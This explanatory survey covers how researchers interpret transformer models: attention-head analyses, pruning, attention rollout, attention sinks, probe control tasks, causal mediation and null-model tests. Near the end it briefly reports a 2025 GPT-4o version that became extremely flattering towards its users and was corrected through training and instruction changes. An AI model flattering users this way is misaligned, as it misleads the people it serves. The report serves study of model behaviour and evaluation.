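Linguists often describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "she ate the cake", "cake" depends on "ate" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "cake". Clark and colleagues ran BERT on newspaper sentences that already had these links marked. For each head and each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of the linked word. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance works best for each type of link.

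| relation | best head | fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| article or other determiner to noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| direct object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| all relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The heads for determiners and direct objects are impressive. The head for nouns that modify other nouns is less so, because always guessing the next word works equally well. No single head does well on grammar as a whole. The information seems to be spread over many heads, because a probe that combined all their attention weights with GloVe vectors for the words found the right grammatical link 77% of the time. The same probe reached only 30% when most of BERT's weights were random, and a probe with GloVe vectors and word distances but no attention reached 58%.

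With 144 heads to choose from, some will match a relation by luck. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) had a good control for this. It compared the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, with a copy that had random weights. For direct objects, the best head in the trained model was right 86.4% of the time and the best in the random copy 12.9%, so luck can't explain the match.

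Htut and colleagues also searched for a head that captures the grammatical structure of whole sentences. From each head's attention weights, they built the tree that joins all the words in a sentence through the links with the largest total weight. The best trees were only slightly better than those from a rule that links each word to its neighbour, even though the tree method was given the correct root word and the rule wasn't.

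Much of BERT's attention has no obvious connection with grammar. BERT adds a separator token (SEP) after each passage of its input. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 falls on these separators. Their inputs were mostly 128 tokens long with two separators, so evenly spread attention would put about 1/64 on them.

Clark and colleagues suggested that weight on the separator is a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. They noticed that heads with a specific function tend to put their weight on the separator when that function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, most words other than nouns attend to the separator. They also found that from layer 5 upwards, small changes to this weight hardly affected BERT's predictions. It is less likely that separators store a summary of the passage for other heads to use. Heads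 should then gather information from the whole passage when they update a separator's vector, but more than 90% of the weight at that point goes to the separators themselves.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted the maps by appearance. They drew each map as a grid, labelled about 400 by hand, and trained an image classifier to label the rest. Five patterns kept recurring:

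- vertical stripes, where every token gives its weight to the same few tokens, nearly always the separator or the marker at the start of the input
- diagonal lines, where tokens give their weight to their neighbours
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where attention stays within one of two input sentences
- everything else, which they called heterogeneous

They thought the last group was the most likely to reflect linguistic structure. It made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the task, which they stressed is only an upper limit on the share of heads that capture such structure.

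### Removing heads

Kovaleva and colleagues also found two heads with unusually large weights between words that play related roles in an event, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". When they disabled each head by making all its weights equal, accuracy didn't fall on any of their tasks, so a head can have an easily recognisable map and still be unnecessary.

Disabling some heads even raised accuracy, by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the whole first layer raised it by 3.2 points on one task. Some of these gains may be luck, since the researchers picked the best results from many ablations on the same examples. The attention maps and the ablations did agree in one case. Two tasks that involve comparing sentences depended on the same two heads, which gave large weights to words that appeared in both sentences.

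Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a trained English–French transformer. Only eight of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, changed the BLEU score significantly when removed one at a time, and removing four of them raised it. Most layers also worked well with a single head. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the translation to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

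In case other heads were compensating, Michel and colleagues also removed many heads together, starting with those that had the lowest values of

$$I_h = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where L is the model's error and $\xi_h$ is a switch that multiplies the output of head h, with 1 for on and 0 for off. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. After that, performance fell sharply.

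Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went much further with translation models that had 48 encoder heads. They first identified heads that mostly pointed to a neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word, or to the rarest word in the sentence. Then they gave each head a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\text{translation error} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

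Voita and colleagues had the network learn which heads to remove by closing their gates. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points, and on film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Heads with identifiable roles tended to be removed last. All the roles were still present when the subtitle model had 17 heads left.

The main reason Voita and colleagues could remove so many more heads is probably that their encoder kept learning during pruning, whereas Michel and colleagues cut heads out of a network that had already been trained. Voita and colleagues also pruned only the encoder in these experiments, and both teams found that attention from the translation to the source sentence was the hardest to do without.

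Pruning shows that an encoder can adapt to work almost as well with the ten remaining heads, but the other 38 may still have contributed before they were removed. Voita and colleagues saw some roles move to other heads as pruning went on, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to match grammatical relations. Models trained from scratch with the reduced number of heads also did worse than the pruned ones, by about half a BLEU point in several cases, so the extra heads may be useful during training.

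Surviving pruning also doesn't show that a head matters because of the role a researcher has given it. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), the correlation between a BERT head surviving pruning and having a heterogeneous attention map was only 0.015. Many of the important heads attended to neighbouring tokens.

Later work moved away from assigning each head a fixed function. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on other heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, as a step from studying single heads to studying pairs that operate together.

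### Different weights with the same output

Pruning tests a head as a whole, but interpreting its attention map also requires the individual attention weights to be meaningful. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long texts, many different sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output.

Suppose a head works on three tokens whose transformed vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also give 1. The first attention map shades the middle token most heavily and the second shades only the other two, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

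In general, let a be the row of weights for one position, and let T be a table with one transformed vector per token. The head's output is aT. Adding a change ã to the weights leaves the output the same, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, if

$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0$$

If there are n tokens and the head has d dimensions, at least n − d − 1 independent changes meet both conditions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a text of 128 tokens allows at least 63 of these changes. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change won't make any of them negative.

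Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. This removes the peak on the separator in BERT's middle layers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated Kovaleva and colleagues' count with effective attention and found fewer vertical stripes and more blocks. But effective attention is harder to read as shares of attention, because it can be negative and needn't sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that does sum to 1.

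However, a head computes its weights from the text and may be unable to produce the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore uses a stricter definition that counts only alternatives the head could produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to Jain and Wallace's substitute weights on similar grounds. The proof also doesn't apply to texts of up to 64 tokens, so the problem usually doesn't affect a map of one short sentence.

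### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, raised a simpler objection, which applies to texts of any length. A head's output at position i is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position j and f is the head's learned transformation. The map shows only the weights, as it did for the medical codes. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

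These invented numbers show the difference it can make:

| token | weight | transformed vector | its length | weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.80 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| ate | 0.15 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.75 |
| the | 0.05 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.10 |

The separator has 80% of the weight, but "ate" adds nearly twice as much to the output, which is (0.84, 0.87).

In 992 Wikipedia passages, the rank correlation between BERT's attention weight on a separator and the length of the separator's transformed vector was −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. This explains how a head can do nothing even though its weights have to sum to 1. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, which the weights alone didn't show.

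Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted better word alignments from a German–English transformer by using vector lengths instead of attention weights. But length ignores direction, so it doesn't show when two long vectors point in opposite directions and cancel out. Later layers may also make no use of what a long vector adds.

### Weights on mixed positions

An attention weight in an upper layer applies to a vector that already mixes information from different words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT still came from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Even so, a simple linear map could identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time.

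Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at each position, so they treat half of the new vector as coming from the old one. If W is a layer's table of weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the table that gives each position a weight of 1 on itself, they compute

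$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

for each layer and multiply the tables together, from the top layer down to the first.

In a two-token example, the first position is 60% token 1 and 40% token 2 after the first layer, and the second position is 30% token 1 and 70% token 2. In the second layer, the first position puts all its weight on the second, so its row of A is (0.5, 0.5). For the first position, rollout gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 for token 1 and 0.55 for token 2. The map of the second layer alone would show 0 and 1.

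Abnar and Zuidema compared plain attention weights with attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a blank and recorded the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the plain weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. In the first layer, where information from different tokens hasn't yet mixed, the plain weights reached 0.69.

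Rollout made little difference on a larger model, a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, where the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with its own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect, on a model that generates text. Rollout scored 23.1 for precision at finding the relevant words in a question-answering dataset, and AtMan's method scored 73.7. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout needs adjusting for models that generate text, because tokens near the start collect extra weight.

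These weak results are not surprising, because rollout ignores the lengths of the vectors and everything that happens between attention layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe list rollout among the long-standing solutions to the problems with attention maps, which seems generous. Researchers still use it, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that rollout scores describe the rollout calculation, not the exact course of the hidden states.

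### Attention sinks

Large language models that generate text put a lot of attention on the first token, much as BERT does on separators. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). The first token is usually a start marker with no meaning of its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports measurements by Qiu and others of a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

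A sink can add almost nothing to the sum and still be essential, because it keeps the other weights small. When a program drops the first few tokens from memory to make room for new text, the model's performance collapses. The example with "ate" and "the" suggests why. Without the separator, softmax would redistribute its weight, raising the other two weights from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.25. The output would change from (0.84, 0.87) to (3.00, 2.75), making it more than three times as long.

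Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters, one with an extra token at the start of every text to serve as a sink. That model could process a continuous stream of text by keeping only the extra token, while the other had to keep several of the first tokens.

One explanation for sinks is that softmax forces every head to give away a total weight of 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. A variant called softmax-1 removes this requirement:

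$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

With softmax-1, all the weights can be close to zero if all the scores are very low. In the simplified mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), softmax-1 reduced the attention of heads that had nothing relevant to attend to.

Softmax doesn't explain why the sink is the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the order of reading. In a model that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first token never receives information from the others, while all of them can draw on it. The sink may also help by slowing how quickly vectors at different positions become alike. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists a related proposal, that the sink limits how much the positions mix, along with work that traces sinks to extremely large values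 in a few coordinates. It also cites an argument that the sink carries information about the whole input and affects the output, so the "do nothing" reading is still disputed.

Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that neither softmax nor reading order fully explains attention sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries a running state forward instead of using softmax attention. One can calculate from the model's internal quantities how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the first token's share grows with depth until it dominates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over repeated passes and can draw on positions in both directions. These sinks move from pass to pass and are often blanks or spaces, but they are consistently the token with the smallest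 norm. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that BERT's separators combine large weights with short vectors.

### Moving attention and checking the result

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context, helping a model retain it over a clause or two. If this effect depends on the attention these tokens receive, giving them more should help the model retain context. They tested this prediction by changing the attention weights of text-generating models.

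Before softmax, Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every such token, in all heads and layers. They then checked that attention had really moved. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects on the retention of context, in percentage points, were:

| model | effect of the extra attention |
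|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | no significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | up to 2.82 better at short distances, up to 1.53 worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | up to 5.03 worse |

Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it, and that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain. In another experiment, they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for the correct word by 0.007, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. A new comma gives the model another position to compute with, whereas the extra attention only reweights existing positions. But the random words were also inserted in random places, so their placement could explain part of the difference.

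Dangal and Shakya checked that the attention had moved before interpreting the result, which is an improvement on most earlier tests. However, they checked it only at five tokens, and the absence of a benefit matters most at 40 to 90. The LLaMA results come from only two random seeds per model. Dangal and Shakya also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention with distance but also use for predictions, so it is unclear how directly the test measured the models' output.

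They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their comparison of LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, the model whose attention fell less was better at retrieval. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, and OPT ranked the right name above three wrong ones 84% of the time, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA. This result gives no reason to reject a relationship, though two models are too few to establish one.

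## How standards of evidence changed after 2019

In October 2018, the BlackboxNLP workshop brought together researchers studying what happens inside neural language models. It attracted 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that the participants had no agreed way to judge the quality of an analysis. Some only checked that their results matched intuition. Others asked people to rate explanations, which measures how plausible an explanation seems rather than how faithfully it describes the model.

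Giulianelli and others had already gone further in the best paper at the workshop. They trained a probe to read from a language model's hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When the probe was wrong, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that would have corrected it, and the language model's own predictions improved.

In 2020 the field's main conference, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), gave interpretability its own track. The track accepted 29 of 95 submissions (31%), compared with 23% for the whole conference (Chai, Schluter and Tetreault, 2020, *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report*). Linzen and Schluter, who helped run these events, had both published critiques of the analogy test.

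### What counts as an explanation

Part of the trouble was the word "interpretable". Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers used it to mean several different things without saying which. A model can be transparent, meaning that people understand how it works. That might require a model small enough to work through by hand, parts that each have an intuitive meaning, or a training procedure with known properties. Or a model can come with post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about its outputs without revealing how it works. People explain their own decisions in this second sense, although their brains are not transparent.

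Lipton also doubted that simple models are always easy to interpret. In a model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted factors, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Researchers often mixed Lipton's two senses of interpretability when they made claims about attention. They defended attention weights as a visible part of the computation, then presented them as reasons for the output.

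In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to state whether they were testing plausibility or faithfulness, and to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Such tests therefore can't rely on ratings like the physician's ratings of explanations for medical codes. They also can't compare explanations with the words people consider important, because a faithful explanation of a mistake may look absurd.

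They also warned against measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. For example, a program could highlight random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

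Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the 2019 dispute over attention to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar inputs and outputs should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful because models can reach the same answer by different methods.

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. For example, researchers can measure how much a prediction changes when they remove the highlighted words, and how much it changes when they keep only those words. This graded view fits the evidence that attention maps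 were more trustworthy for patients with diabetes than for those without. But Jacovi and Goldberg left open how faithful an explanation has to be before anyone should rely on it.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe itself learns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones. "Cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence, and "quickly" as a plural noun. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

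They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. These are results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| probe | real tags | random tags | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

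All three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags. But the second can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

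Hewitt and Liang's control task method assumes that only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its method, which queries a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method tested, although another comparison in the paper suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the hidden states. This measure accounts for the effort of learning the labels and doesn't require tuning the probe against a control task.

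Even so, control tasks have become routine. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between sequences and finds that, on strings of brackets, real probes score 100% and control probes 24%, no better than guessing from position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run, a technique called patching. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes score higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

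The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also presents control tasks as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the probed property. This is reasonable, but high selectivity can't show that the model uses that property.

### Claims that can turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that missing controls were a symptom of a deeper problem. Researchers, they said, often showed an appealing picture without saying what result would have proved them wrong.

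Their main example was the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and others found that several methods produced nearly the same maps after they replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds edges in an image without using the network. People find edges important in pictures, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the classifier.

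Pictures of what a unit responds to can mislead similarly. If a unit responds to random static, a program that searches for its ideal image may produce a plain grey square instead of static. Even an accurate picture doesn't show that the unit is responsible for a specific part of the task, or that other units resemble it.

Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition but turn it into hypotheses that could fail. The work on grammatical number in LSTMs meets this standard well. If unit 776 stores plural subjects, ablating it should damage agreement with plural subjects but not with singular ones, and it does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to the standard than earlier work did. It adds that a testable claim about a model's faults needs a stable component, predictable effects from changing it, and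 clear criteria for success, which current methods often lack.

### Causal mediation, step by step

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a more precise kind of intervention from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues applied this to language models by treating a unit or attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin, between the model's input and its output.

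They gave the language model GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and compared its probabilities for the next word:

$$y = \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1\%}{22.4\%} \approx 0.14$$

Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To find how much of this passes through one unit, they made two further measurements. Some invented results show how they work:

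1. Keep "nurse" in the sentence, but set the unit to the value it has when the sentence contains "man". If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5.
2. Change "nurse" to "man", but hold the unit at its "nurse" value. If the ratio reaches 13.0, the direct effect is 13.0/0.14 − 1 = 91.9.

In this example, most of the effect bypasses the unit. The two effects add up to 92.4, close to the total. This isn't guaranteed in a network that combines its parts in complicated ways, but Vig and colleagues found that it was approximately true of GPT-2. They also found that a fairly small number of components carried much of the effect, that some amplified each other, and that larger models showed larger effects.

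This improves on setting a unit to zero, because the unit actually takes the new value on real text. Researchers can also run the same sentence with and without the change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. However, the effect measures more than bias. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, because it would correctly give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man".

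### Two communities

Most of the researchers who now call their work mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image networks. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal workings from saliency maps, which were then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision but were losing credibility.

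Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the group turned to language models. It compared its work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Many newcomers joined the field because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, which many NLP researchers didn't read. They often didn't know the NLP literature.

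Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' approach was new in vision research but largely continued existing work in language. The newcomers and earlier NLP researchers both studied single units, attention heads, probes and directions between vectors. They also had the same arguments about whether correlation is enough and whether a probe finds structure or creates it. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on many of the earlier studies of units, complained publicly that a new paper left out about five years of research on its subject.

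Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and another team had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda's guide to the field also classed patching as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as not mechanistic, which suggests that the label "mechanistic" depended on more than the method used.

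In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) see a larger change, from earlier research that mostly explained particular outputs to mechanistic research on what a model represents and what algorithms it carries out. They compare this to the 1960s, when psychologists stopped explaining behaviour only by stimulus and response and began to study mental representations.

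That describes computer vision better than NLP. Davies and Khakzar themselves say that the two approaches began at about the same time, and they count probing as research on representations, so much of the older NLP work belongs to what they call the new approach. Their case is stronger for research on algorithms. Induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, explain how a model can continue the sequence A B A B A with B. One head records at each position which token came before it. At the final A, a second head uses those records to find the tokens that followed earlier As, which are Bs, and makes B more likely to come next. Neither head's attention map would explain the prediction on its own.

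Researchers then looked for circuits, groups of components that together reproduce most of a model's performance on a narrow task. They continued to publish attention maps, but Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that researchers more often backed these up with causal tests. Bau and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues had already used interventions on LSTMs, but later researchers more routinely combined interventions with a step-by-step account. Even induction heads fall short of a complete explanation, because something in the model first has to detect that the text is repeating.

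### Vector arithmetic inside the model

Researchers also kept subtracting one vector from another after the dispute over analogies. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this practice in task vectors and steering vectors. Ilharco and others introduced task vectors in a 2023 paper. They computed each one by subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after extra training on a task. Adding this vector to the original weights gave the model the skill, and subtracting it could weaken an unwanted behaviour.

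A steering vector changes a model's hidden states instead of its weights. The same year, Turner and others ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference between the resulting hidden states to the model's own as it generated text. Antverg and Belinkov had earlier changed selected units in a similar way to shift verbs from the present tense to the past.

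Both methods intervene on the network, so they avoid the main weakness of the 2013 analogies, in which researchers did arithmetic on vectors outside the network. If the vector has no influence on the model, the output won't change as intended. But success shows only that the model responds to the added vector. The model may normally reach the same result in another way.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick came closer to showing that language models do vector arithmetic themselves in a 2023 paper on "word2vec-style" mechanisms. They found that when a model has to name the capital of Poland, a layer often adds a vector that turns a country into its capital. These vectors had the same effect when the researchers inserted them into other contexts. The mechanism appeared when the model had to recall the answer from training, but not when it could copy the answer from the prompt. This kind of evidence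 was missing when "king − man + woman" became famous, although it covers only a few relations.

### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to track the people's emotions. They had tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar results.

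Its first demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. It averages each sentence's vectors in each layer, then finds the directions along which these averages vary most. It then checks whether a sentence's position along each direction correlates with the review's tone. Several correlations pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though the model has learned nothing. With 200 tests, about ten should pass by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them.

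The correction doesn't help with a probe, which can predict tone from the random model better than chance. The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question. One can randomise all the weights or only some layers, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Rotating a layer at random keeps its information but mixes up its units, which makes it a good test of claims about single units. Whatever the null model, one repeats the analysis on many copies and computes

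$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of copies}}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies can be enough to get p below 0.05, since if none matches, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to three sets of probes, using 100 random copies of the model for each. Probes for the tone of 1,000 film-review sentences did well above chance on every layer of the trained BERT, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third set predicted the locations of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. Its word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and after passing through random layers they still accounted for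 about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random layers, so training had added something.

Like the random networks in earlier controls, the random BERT probably passed on real information about tone that was already in the text. The null model rules out crediting the trained layers with that information. However, a non-significant difference on 1,000 sentences doesn't prove that training added nothing, especially as the later layers showed an upward trend.

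### Why interventions can fit several explanations

Null models don't settle every question, because a real mechanism may have several descriptions that fit equally well. The paper's example is a tiny network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero:

| input | full network | only A kept | only B kept | full network with A forced to 1 | "only B" circuit with A forced to 1 |
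|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth columns match the second, so "A does it" and "B does it" both pass the test. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are identical. Ablating either unit alone also changes nothing, so a researcher could conclude that neither matters.

When the input is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the full network output 1, but the circuit that contains only B wrongly predicts 0, so this test rules that circuit out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units passes both tests. Like the changes Vig and colleagues made, these tests give a unit a value it takes on another input. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which units can substitute for each other, or on which texts. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, *Single-Direction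 Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*, gives a similar warning about removing one direction at a time.

A 2026 revision of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to several objections. Against the view that better methods will solve the problem, it argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and restrictions on probes, are statistical remedies under other names. It also argues that even if each network carries out one true algorithm, researchers still need evidence that singles it out. Where several explanations fit, it recommends reporting all of them. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

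Four months before the salmon paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defended the field against a different complaint, that it is hopeless or useless. Potts argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway, because people built the networks and can inspect them completely. He also listed practical benefits. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of some rivals to the transformer, and the study of attention sinks contributed to other improvements.

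Potts was less positive about interpretability's usefulness for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed circuits or units to find or fix the problem. Potts still favoured a long-term investment in interpretability, but said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour for now.

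Practical success of the kind Potts wanted would be welcome evidence, but it also needs controls. If steering a model along a supposed "honesty" direction makes its answers more accurate, researchers still need to check whether steering along a random direction of the same length does the same.
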